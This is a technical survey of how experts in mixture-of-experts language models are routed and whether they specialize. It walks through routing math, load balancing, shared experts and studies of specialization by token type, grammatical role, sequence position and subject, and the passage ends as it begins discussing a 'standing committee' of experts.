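# Expert specialization in mixture-of-experts language models and what it shows about modularity

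## What is an expert, and what would make a model modular?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text, using only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Many of its layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each piece. Engineers adopted this design to save computation, and most large open models now use it. If different experts process different text, perhaps one holds the model's knowledge and skill in mathematics and another holds those in law, and a researcher could study, delete or reuse a subject by finding its experts. Whether this is true depends on how the experts divide the work and on what "modular" means.

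### Tokens, hidden states and layers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer of the model revises in turn. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers stored in the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, measured in nats, and lower is better.

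Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take in the word "river" from earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, write the two steps in essentially this form, leaving out some rescaling:

$$u_t = \text{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_t) + h_t, \qquad h'_t = \text{FFN}(u_t) + u_t$$

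Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ when it enters the layer and $h'_t$ is its hidden state when it leaves. Attention and the feed-forward network each add a correction to this vector, so a token that skipped the feed-forward step would still reach the next layer, only without that correction. Because attention comes first, the feed-forward network receives different vectors for the same word in different sentences.

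The feed-forward network itself is simple. In the models studied in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024), it consists of three matrices and a fixed nonlinear function:

$$E(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(W_{\text{up}}\,x \odot \text{Act}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\big)$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the vector in the large brackets is a neuron, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the neurons' values into the correction the network adds.

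### One routing step

In a dense model, every token uses the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with $N$ feed-forward networks, called experts, which have the same structure but separate parameters. All tokens still use the same attention layers, so much of the model would be shared even if the experts were perfectly specialized.

The router is a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by its matrix to get one score per expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

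$$r = W_r\,x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities (top-k routing), runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

If a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, the router might give a token scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -1.0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The token goes only to experts 1 and 2. The layer's output is 0.61 times expert 1's output plus 0.22 times expert 2's output.

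Many models renormalize first, dividing the two weights by their sum of 0.83 to get 0.73 and 0.27. The model in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) gets the same weights by applying softmax to only the two highest scores. OLMoE, a fully open model (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., *OLMoE*, 2024), keeps the original probabilities. All three methods choose the same experts because softmax preserves the order of the scores, as a footnote in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out, but the size of the result differs. If all four scores were equal, the two chosen experts would get weights of 0.25 each without renormalizing and 0.5 each with it. In a model like OLMoE, the correction is therefore weaker when the router's scores are close together.

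The router makes this choice separately for each token, and every layer has its own router and experts, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. Each token in a sentence about calculus therefore takes its own path through the layers, rather than the whole sentence going to one expert. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, which allows more than 4.4 billion combinations in a single layer.

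### Why engineers adopted the design

The motive was to add parameters without a matching increase in computation. In a dense model, adding parameters means more arithmetic for every token, but a layer of experts can store many more networks while each token still passes through only $k$ of them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, were the first to make this work on a large scale. They placed a layer of experts inside a recurrent network, the usual kind of language model before attention-based models replaced it, and held computation roughly constant while adding experts. Their largest model in that series had 4,096 experts, of which four processed each input. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 24% lower than that of models with the same computation and no such store of experts. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*,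 later applied the idea to attention-based models and treated the number of parameters as something to scale separately from computation.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran a more recent controlled comparison. They trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that stores 6.9 billion but uses only 1.3 billion, its active parameters, for each token. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third as many tokens. This took about half the time rather than a third, because the larger model processed fewer tokens per second. It also needs memory for all 6.9 billion parameters, including those of idle experts. These gains require only that the experts differ from one another in some useful way, not that they correspond to school subjects.

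### Load balancing

Without balancing, the router tends to leave most of the experts nearly unused. Shazeer and colleagues found that it sent nearly everything to the same few experts, and that the imbalance reinforced itself: those experts got more training, so they improved, and the router's scores for them rose further. In a model with 256 experts and no balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. With balancing terms added to the loss, the busiest expert received 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6. Muennighoff and colleagues found the same problem in a modern model. Without balancing, the router in the first layer at first sent every token to one expert and later began using a second, while the rest remained almost unused.

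The standard remedy is the extra loss term that Fedus and colleagues defined for the Switch Transformer:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

For a batch of training text, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave to that expert. In the Switch Transformer, each token goes to one expert. If all $N$ experts are equally busy, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, so the sum of $f_i P_i$ over the experts is $1/N$, and the whole term, which is $\alpha N$ times that sum, equals $\alpha$. If every token goes to the same expert with probability 1, the term equals $\alpha N$. Training reduces the term through $P_i$, because $f_i$ is computed from a count and does not change smoothly. It lowers the router's probability for each expert in proportion to how busy that expert is. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$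 from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which was enough to even out the load without overwhelming the main objective.

The load-balancing term depends only on each expert's total load, so a router that sorted tokens by subject and one that sorted them by spelling could both satisfy it completely. However, the way developers apply the term influences how training divides the tokens.

### Shared experts

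Some models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. The layer's output is then

$$y = \sum_{s} E^{\text{shared}}_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Dai and colleagues argued that this would help experts specialize. Tokens that go to different experts still need much of the same common knowledge, so several experts end up storing copies of it. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once and free the others for narrower things. To test this, they switched off the shared expert in a model with two billion parameters and let each token use one more ordinary expert to keep the amount of computation the same. The loss rose sharply, from 1.808 to 2.414, so the shared expert held something that the others could not supply.

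That does not prove that a shared expert improves a model, since a model trained without one would have put the common knowledge elsewhere, and the evidence is divided. Muennighoff and colleagues trained matched models with and without a shared expert and found the shared version slightly worse. They attributed this to lost flexibility, since choosing 3 experts from 31 allows 4,495 combinations, while choosing 4 from 32 allows 35,960. However, *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) adopts most of OLMoE's architecture and lists adding a shared expert among its improvements. Either way, a shared expert cannot be a module for a particular subject, because every token passes through it.

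### Where the word "expert" came from

The term "expert" is much older than mixture-of-experts language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) tried to solve a problem that arises when one network learns several tasks, where the changes that help with one task disturb what the network has learned for another. They proposed using several "expert" networks and a gating network, a precursor of the router, to assign each case to one of them. They tested the system on distinguishing four vowels from two acoustic measurements, using recordings of 75 speakers. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs, and different experts came to concentrate on different pairs. The system reached the same accuracy as an ordinary network in about half as many passes through the data. In every run, only two or three experts ended up being used, an imbalance that later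 designers had to counter.

In the companion paper, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, a system had two tasks, identifying an object in an image and locating it. Every time, one expert learned to identify the object and another learned to locate it. Jacobs and Jordan called the architecture modular, and the description fits because each task had its own expert.

Present-day language models differ greatly from these early systems. In the what-and-where experiment, the gating network received a label identifying the task, whereas a modern router receives only the hidden state. Each early expert was a complete network that produced an answer, while a modern expert is only part of one layer. In training, Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert separately on the whole answer. They avoided scoring a weighted blend of the experts' outputs because each expert would then learn to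 correct the error left by the others, and many experts would end up sharing each case. A modern layer with $k$ greater than 1 adds its experts' outputs together, which is the kind of blend they had reason to expect would produce cooperation.

People still expect experts to specialize by subject. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) write in *RouterInterp* that it is natural to guess that one expert handles medical text, another mathematics and another storytelling, but that earlier researchers had trouble finding any such pattern.

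### Three claims that "modular" can make

In the what-and-where system, the "where" expert was the one used for "where" problems. Removing it would have ruined that task and spared the other, and it could have done the task alone. These properties occur together when there are two clearly distinct tasks and one expert for each. In a language model, an expert can have some of them without the rest, so they need separate names.

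- Selectivity: the model uses an expert more for one kind of input than for others. Counting where the router sends tokens is enough to establish it.
- Necessity: removing a set of experts harms one ability and leaves the others largely intact. Establishing it takes an intervention, since someone has to remove the experts and test the model on several abilities.
- Sufficiency: a set of experts can perform a domain's tasks with the other experts removed. A domain here means a subject or kind of text, such as law or code.

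An expert can be selective for a domain without being necessary or sufficient for it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer has eight experts and sends each token to one of them. Expert A processes 60 of every 100 tokens in mathematical text and only 10 of every 100 elsewhere, so it is strongly selective for mathematics. Expert B has learned nearly the same operations and usually ranks second in the router's scores. If A is removed, its tokens go to B with hardly any loss in performance, so A is not necessary. If the other seven experts are removed instead, A must also process the remaining 40 tokens in every 100, such as "the", "suppose" and commas. A has had little training on these tokens, so performance on mathematics falls, which means A is not sufficient either. Without B, removing A might well damage mathematics and little else, which would make A necessary, but A still could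 not process mathematical text well on its own.

Real models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes experts that are selective for some domains but also serve others. Redundancy like expert B's is also common. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the most heavily weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, however, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. For much of the network, then, selection by the router is poor evidence that the model needed an expert.

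Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested necessity directly in Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. They used routing counts to pick six families of experts that seemed to specialize in a language or skill, and recorded their predictions before removing any experts. A family passed if removing it damaged its own language or skill clearly more than removing random experts did, and if the worst damage elsewhere was no more than a third as large. (They call the second condition "selectivity", but here it is part of necessity because it concerns the effects of removal.) Under their stricter statistical rule, only the Arabic family passed. Removing four of the other five did real damage to their own language or skill, but these families failed because the damage elsewhere was too large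 or could not be shown statistically to be within the limit.

Models with ordinary training also do poorly on sufficiency. Wang and colleagues trained one with 128 experts per layer, then tested it on a range of academic subjects, keeping only the experts most relevant to each subject. Scores on that subject's test questions fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left.

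## Do experts specialize by token type, syntax or position?

Selectivity is the easiest kind of specialization to measure. Before 2025, most researchers who counted which tokens reached which expert found experts that were selective for certain words, punctuation marks or parts of speech, and few that were selective for a subject. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this, but the degree of selectivity varies widely between models, and several of the older measurements cannot separate selectivity for a subject from selectivity for the words common in it.

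### Early examples, 2017 to 2022

Shazeer and colleagues gave some of the first examples of specialization, from a system that translated English into French. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, had a layer of 2,048 experts, four of which processed each token. For a given expert, the researchers sorted the tokens in a training batch by routing weight and printed the top of the list with the neighbouring words. Expert 381's list had "researchers", "innovation" and similar words. Expert 2004's had "rapidly", "swift" and "quick", but also "volatile". Expert 752's consisted of the word "a" in one kind of phrase, such as "plays a critical", "taken a leading" and "have a central". If routing had depended only on the token itself, that list would have included other uses of "a", so context must have affected the choice.

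These are three experts out of 2,048, and the lists contain only the tokens with the highest weights. Even if an expert's top ten tokens fit a clear pattern, most of the tokens it processes may not.

In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) studied a next-token prediction model with more experts, sending each token to one of 128. They replaced the load-balancing loss with an algorithm that gives each expert the same number of tokens during training while maximizing the total of the router's scores. Because neighbouring tokens usually come from the same domain, the team worried that balancing within a few documents would stop experts from specializing by domain. They therefore shuffled tokens between machines before assigning them.

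Even so, many of the assignments seemed to depend on local information, often just the current token. Lewis and colleagues listed the most frequent tokens for 21 selected experts. One expert had "two", "50" and "80", another had "his", "its" and "their", another had "is", "was" and "been", and another had single letters that begin a split word. They suggested that the tokens in such a group have similar continuations. For example, a noun or an adjective usually follows "his" or "their", so the same parameters can help with both. They added that many other experts depended on longer context and were harder to display.

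If the router mostly reads the current token, a lookup table might do its job. Roller and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, built a model that way. Before training, they fixed a hash function that assigns each entry in the vocabulary to an expert, and they removed the router:

$$h_t = \text{FFN}_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(\bar{h}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token and $\bar{h}_t$ is its hidden state. The token "bank" goes to the same expert in every sentence. The expert still receives the hidden state, so it can treat a river bank and a savings bank differently.

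In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) describe hash routing as competitive with learned routing, and ask how models without a learned router can do so well if specialization matters. Any consistent way of dividing the tokens may be enough, though that leaves open what a learned router does.

Zoph and colleagues also examined a model of their own, which was trained to fill in blanks. Its encoder reads text in which numbered placeholders stand for missing passages, and its decoder writes those passages. Each half has six layers of 32 experts. The team ran a batch of text through the model and checked by hand which tokens went to which experts. Every encoder layer had at least one expert that mainly processed placeholders. Other encoder experts handled punctuation, verbs ("died", "falling", "identified"), proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions, and one handled visual words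 such as "dark" and "upper". The team says it picked these examples from many experts with no clear pattern.

For the placeholders, they also measured how widely the router spread them, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{32} q_i \ln q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the fraction of placeholders that go to expert $i$. An even spread over all 32 experts gives $\ln 32$, or about 3.5. In the encoder the entropy ranged from 2.2 in the first of these layers down to 1.2 in the last, equivalent to an even spread over about nine experts and about three. In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to about 30 experts, and the team found no meaningful specialization by syntax or meaning there either.

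They suspected that the training task was responsible. The decoder routed tokens in groups of 456, compared with 2,048 in the encoder, and placeholders made up more of its text, so each group had less variety to divide among the experts. Decoders in general do not seem to be the problem, because the model that Lewis and colleagues studied was also a decoder.

A multilingual version of the model had similar encoder experts that worked across languages. One processed both "for" and its French equivalent "pour", and another processed articles and conjunctions in several languages. Those words are separate vocabulary entries, so this grouping follows grammatical function rather than token identity. Zoph and colleagues found no expert devoted to one language.

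### Mixtral and its replication

*Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024) looked for subject experts in Mixtral, a strong open model with eight experts per layer. It counted how often the model used each expert on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, in the first layer (layer 0), a middle one (layer 15) and the last (layer 31). In each of the three layers, the model used the experts in nearly the same proportions for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy texts from PhilPapers.

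The one exception was DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises, but the difference was marginal. The difference was clearest in the first and last layers, where hidden states are most closely tied to the input and output tokens. The team attributed it to the text being artificial and covering only a narrow part of ordinary language. They also coloured samples of text by each token's top-ranked expert. In code, the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and the tokens that make up "self" in Python often went to the same expert. The team concluded that the choice of experts followed syntax more closely than domain.

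These counts rule out a biology expert in the ordinary sense, at least in those three layers, but context could still affect routing. The router could send an expert the same share of words from two subjects, but different words from each. Eight experts per layer is also a coarse division, and many newer models have far more.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert $E_i$ and each part $u$ of the collection, they computed a ratio:

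$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

The numerator is the fraction of the expert's tokens that come from $u$, and the denominator is the fraction of all tokens that do. If code made up 8% of all tokens and 24% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 3. In an early, a middle and a late layer, the ratios clustered around 1. If each source had its own group of dedicated experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

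That confirms the Mixtral result for the typical expert, on a model from a different developer. But some experts had strong peaks on GitHub code or ArXiv papers, and a small minority of experts has little effect on a distribution over all pairs of experts and sources. Lasy and colleagues also point out that the parts of the Pile are only a rough stand-in for domains. A domain such as statistics could be spread over several of them.

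### OpenMoE and the vocabulary confound

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for routing by token type in *OpenMoE*. They trained a family of open models and studied one with 32 experts per layer, two of them active for each token. They first compared text from different sources, mostly in the third layer of experts, and found almost even use of the experts. Expert 21 was used slightly more for code and expert 10 for books. Expert use also differed little among four programming languages, including Assembly and Python.

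The pattern was much clearer when Xue and colleagues counted by token type. The token "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be a word or the start of "another". Yet each token went to the same few experts almost regardless of the words around it, which they called context-independent specialization. Similar tokens also went to the same expert. For example, expert 30's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31's included "can", "will" and "would".

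Their lists also explained why expert 21 looked like a technical specialist, chosen disproportionately often for most of the code and mathematics data. Its top tokens included "=", "and" and the line break, which are more frequent in code and mathematics than elsewhere. An expert that responds only to token types will seem to specialize in any domain where those types are common.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the router looks only at token type and sends expert X 90% of equals signs and line breaks, along with 2% of all other tokens.

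| Token group | Share of tokens in code | Share of tokens in novels | Fraction sent to expert X |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" and line breaks | 20% | 3% | 90% |
| All other tokens | 80% | 97% | 2% |

Expert X receives 19.6% of the tokens in code (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02) and 4.6% of those in novels (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02). A count by domain therefore shows X receiving more than four times as large a share of tokens in code, even though the router handles an equals sign the same way in both.

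The remedy is to work out how much of the difference vocabulary alone predicts. For an expert $X$ and a domain $D$, that prediction is

$$P_{\text{vocab}}(X \mid D) = \sum_v P(v \mid D)\,P(X \mid v)$$

where $v$ runs over the token types, $P(v \mid D)$ is how common each type is in the domain, and $P(X \mid v)$ is how often that type goes to the expert across all text. If expert X actually received 25% of the tokens in code, vocabulary would account for 19.6 points and the other 5.4 would need another explanation, such as context. A simpler check is to take one token type, say "and", and compare where it goes in code and in novels.

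Without such a check, it is often unclear whether an apparent domain expert specializes in the domain or in its tokens. In OpenMoE, Chinese text tended to go to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean text to expert 14, but Xue and colleagues note that different languages mostly use different tokens. They gave a similar explanation for the distinctive routing of mathematics questions, which contain more special tokens than other tasks. Mixtral's slight exception for synthetic mathematics may have the same cause.

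Beyond OpenMoE, the effect of token type varies by model. Xue and colleagues also found a strong effect in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, perhaps because Mixtral was upcycled, meaning built from copies of a trained dense model. Lasy and colleagues later measured the effect in two other models. They counted how often the router sent each token type to each expert, then used only those counts to predict its choices on other text. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is averaged over experts, with 1 as a perfect score. Predictions from token type alone scored 0.564 in a late layer of OLMoE but only 0.296 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Adding the previous token raised the scores to 0.633 and 0.356.

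In gpt-oss-20b, the score from token type alone also varied with depth, falling from 0.472 at layer 4 to 0.296 at layer 12, then rising to 0.369 at layer 20. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the experts used for the word "bank" differed by 86% between a sentence about a river and one about finance. So the claim that a token goes to the same experts in any context describes OpenMoE well, but not mixture-of-experts models in general.

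### Parts of speech

Groups such as "have", "has" and "had" suggest that routers might sort tokens by grammatical role. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) tested this in six open models, including Mixtral and OLMoE. The study used 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) in which each word already had a part-of-speech label. When a word was split into several tokens, each token received the word's label.

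In each layer of a model with top-$k$ routing, they found the $k$ experts that processed the most nouns and computed the share of all nouns that those experts handled. They did the same for 12 other categories and averaged the results. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts, even routing would give 25%, and the actual average was 50.2%. In OLMoE, even routing would give 12.5%, and the average was 48.8%. Across the six models, the average exceeded even routing by 25 to 36 percentage points. Some of the largest shares were for punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5% of it.

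Some of that excess may have nothing to do with grammar, because an expert that receives more tokens of every kind will receive more than an even share of nouns, verbs and punctuation. Antoine and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of parts of speech at each expert with the mix in the whole text. They found that the mixes differed, by more in some models than in others, but that the size of the differences was hard to interpret.

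They then tested whether they could predict a token's part of speech from its whole path through the model. They trained a small neural network to predict it using only the experts chosen in every layer. The network was right for 75% of tokens in OLMoE and for 80 to 89% in the other five models. Using only the top-ranked expert in each layer hardly changed the results. In three of the models, removing the early layers reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones, so the early routers there carried more information about part of speech.

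This is weaker evidence for syntax than it seems. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is more accurate than predicting from any of the paths. A path that only identified the word, and did so imperfectly, could therefore produce these results. This is more likely because the team split the data token by token, so common words appear in both the training and test portions, and the network could learn the usual path of "the". Words with two roles would make a better test, because token type could not explain "run" taking one path as a noun and another as a verb.

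OLMoE had the largest excess over even routing of the six models, yet guesses based on its paths were the least accurate. A model can evidently concentrate nouns on a few experts in each layer without separating them from other words, since the same experts can also receive many verbs.

Work from 2026 still finds syntactic preferences, but usually partial ones. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that a bilingual model's router favoured experts 1 and 3 for test sentences about grammar and experts 3 to 5 for those about syntax. The sets overlap, and no category relied on a single expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts that perform precise structural tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), and may receive tokens from any subject.

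### Position in the sequence, runs and dropped tokens

Researchers have also reported that routing is "positional", but they use the word for three patterns that each need their own evidence: routing that depends on a token's place in the sequence, runs of neighbouring tokens that share an expert, and the dropping of tokens late in a sequence.

Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) argued in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* that a token's position in the sequence plays a crucial role in routing. They recorded the vectors that OLMoE's first router receives for sequences of 256 tokens, then trained a linear classifier, about as simple as the router itself, to predict each vector's position. The classifier identified the correct half of the sequence 91.7% of the time (50% by chance) and the correct quarter 75.9% of the time (25% by chance). It found the exact position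 only 3.6% of the time (0.4% by chance), and it could not distinguish odd positions from even ones.

Rough position is therefore available to the router, presumably because the preceding attention step uses the distances between tokens. The router may still not use it. A linear classifier can pick out any direction in the hidden state that carries position, including one that the router's matrix ignores.

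Their more direct measurement gives little sign that OLMoE's router does use it. They plotted how often experts were active at each of the first 512 positions, and the rates for OLMoE fluctuated around a constant average. Some experts in small Switch Transformers had long stretches of high activity, but Bershatsky and Oseledets suggest that this could come from sending each token to a single expert, or even from a software bug. Xue and colleagues had earlier seen some preference for particular positions in OpenMoE. Such plots are hard to interpret, however, because content also changes with position. For example, documents often begin with titles and headings.

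The evidence that consecutive tokens tend to go to the same expert is much stronger. "Mixtral of Experts" reports how often a token and the next one had the same top-ranked expert. With eight experts, random choice would produce a match 12.5% of the time. The actual rate varied with the source of the text, from 13.6 to 14.9% at layer 0, 23.6 to 28.4% at layer 15, and 19.7 to 26.3% at layer 31.

They also counted cases in which the two tokens shared at least one of their two experts. The rate expected by chance is higher for this measure, about 46%, because the next token avoids both of the previous token's experts with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%. The actual rate at layer 15 was 62 to 67%.

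Uneven use of the experts could raise the number of repeats, but probably not by this much. If one expert were top-ranked for a quarter of all tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, independent choices would match only about 14% of the time. Routing by token type doesn't readily explain the runs either, since neighbouring tokens are usually of different types. A more likely cause is that attention has by then given neighbouring tokens some of the same context, making their hidden states more alike. That would fit with Xue and colleagues finding no strong effect of token type in Mixtral.

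Bershatsky and Oseledets also found that experts in OLMoE and the Switch Transformers stayed active over longer runs of tokens than random choice would produce, with the longest runs in the middle layers. They counted this as evidence of spatial structure. But a run can begin anywhere in a text, so it does not show that the router responds to a token's position in the sequence.

To keep the load on each machine predictable, some models limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. When an expert is full, the model drops any further tokens meant for it, and they continue without that expert's output. Earlier tokens get places first, so the model mostly drops later ones. If a text has many line breaks and they all go to one expert, that expert fills up quickly.

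Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE dropped few tokens on text like its training data, even after position 1,500, but dropped a large share of the later tokens on multilingual text and on conversations with instructions. They reasoned that the router had learned early in training to balance one mixture of text and could not balance another. Further training on conversations did not help. Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE do not limit how many tokens each expert can process, but both models also dropped late tokens when the team imposed such a limit.

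Xue and colleagues thought this probably explained why their chat model did worse on the second turn of a conversation, where its score on a standard test fell from 4.69 to 3.26 out of 10. There is reason to doubt this, because in their own comparison TinyLLaMA's score fell slightly further, from 4.08 to 2.54, even though it is a dense model and so drops no tokens.

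## Do some experts prefer particular subjects?

Mixtral's routing counts were almost the same for every subject. In other models, expert use differs by subject, sometimes by a large factor, but researchers disagree about how much. They disagree partly because the models themselves differ and partly because each team measured expert use in its own way.

### OLMoE's two measures

Muennighoff and colleagues defined one measure for domains and another for token types. Domain specialization is the share of a domain's tokens that an expert processes:

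$$\text{domain specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N^{(k)}_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens for which $E_i$ is among the $k$ highest-ranked experts. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so if it used them evenly, each expert would process 12.5% of the tokens.

The team treated each source of text as a domain and examined the first, middle and last layers (0, 7 and 15). On arXiv papers and GitHub code, many experts processed far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens. In the most extreme case, the first expert in layer 0 processed nearly 100% of the tokens in arXiv papers. On C4, a broad collection of web pages, the shares were much closer to 12.5%.

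Vocabulary alone can hardly explain that extreme case. If routing depended only on token type, nearly every common token in the papers, including "the", "of" and the comma, would have to go to that expert wherever it occurred. The expert would then also process a large part of ordinary web text, but the experts are used more evenly on C4. Even in layer 0, the router receives some context because attention comes before it.

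The second measure, vocabulary specialization, is the share of a token type's occurrences that go to an expert:

$$\text{vocabulary specialization}(E_i, x) = \frac{N^{(k)}_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

Muennighoff and colleagues computed vocabulary specialization in two ways, taking $x$ to be either the token the model has just read or the token it is about to predict. When they counted only each token's top-ranked expert, specialization was higher in later layers. In those layers, it was also higher for the predicted token than for the token just read, so the predicted token is a better guide to routing there.

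Some experts in layer 7 look like subject specialists, judging by their tokens. Expert 7 was top-ranked for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80% of those of "Quran", and expert 43 for 95% of those of "Iraq". Expert 37's tokens included days of the week, "Olympic" and "rugby". Expert 27, which processed many letters from scripts such as Cyrillic and Devanagari, had the highest average, about 90%.

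The lists also help explain some differences between domains. Expert 4 is active on both GitHub and arXiv, and its tokens include "sq", "YR" and "GHz". The team suggests that it specializes in measurements, which are common in scientific papers and probably in code but rarer in books. Expert 3, whose tokens include "brother", "daughter" and "husband", is among the three busiest experts on books. Some of OLMoE's domain specialization is therefore probably vocabulary specialization, although neither measure shows how much.

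A high domain score also does not mean that an expert is used only for that domain. An expert that processed every token would score 100% on every domain, including arXiv papers.

### How other models compare

When Muennighoff and colleagues applied the domain measure to Mixtral, every expert stayed close to the even share of 25% in every layer and domain they examined. They suggested that upcycling was the cause, since experts that begin as identical copies may never become different enough to specialize.

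This is plausible, but Mixtral's experts are also fewer and larger than OLMoE's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of upcycling.

Training many small experts from scratch does not guarantee strong specialization. *MoE Lens* (2026) examined DeepSeekMoE and found that only a few experts handled much more than an even share of any domain, while most showed little domain preference. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for measuring expert specialization, found that two much larger models, GLM 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, used their experts almost evenly across tasks.

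On the same benchmark, expert use in Alibaba's Qwen3 models differed clearly between domains, but the domains that stood out varied by model. In the version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons at length before answering, expert use was dense and clustered on science and sparser on code and mathematics. In the version that answers directly, it was most concentrated on general knowledge and mathematics. In the largest Qwen3 model, it was concentrated on science and law but nearly even on general knowledge. Since the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same architecture, which domains stand out may depend on training after the initial stage or on the kind of text each version writes.

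The balancing method also affects how much experts specialize by subject. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two models with 16 billion parameters, one trained with a balancing loss and one balanced without it. On text from the Pile, expert load differed more between domains in the model without the loss. The report's explanation is that the loss required balance within each sequence of text. Lewis and colleagues had shuffled tokens to avoid a similar problem.

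Models tend to use similar experts for related subjects. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded how often a model used each expert in each domain and compared the resulting profiles. The profiles for mathematics, physics and computer science were similar, while those for mathematics and law differed more. This is some evidence that routing follows subject matter, though mathematics and physics also share notation and vocabulary.

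*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) looked for specialists by subtracting each expert's rate of use on ordinary English text from its rate on another kind of text. The differences in a layer add up to zero because every token uses the same number of experts. In nearly every comparison, a few experts had large positive differences and most had slightly negative ones. In gpt-oss-20b, this method identified nine experts for mathematics and 63 for languages other than English, with none in common.

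Lasy and colleagues found nearly even routing for most experts in the same model. The two findings are compatible because nine experts are a small share of the model's 768 (32 in each of 24 layers).

One layer of another model appears to have more specialists. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a language model labelled each of the layer's 128 experts based on the words most closely associated with that expert, then grouped the labels into domains. The labels include "statistical analysis and research methods" and "database-backed web application code", but also "code indentation and block syntax formatting". Each label gives only the theme of those words, and the expert may process much else.

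### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialization by domain is much weaker than people believe. In their account, a small "standing committee" of experts handles most of the processing in every subject, and the other experts play a smaller role, supplying domain knowledge.

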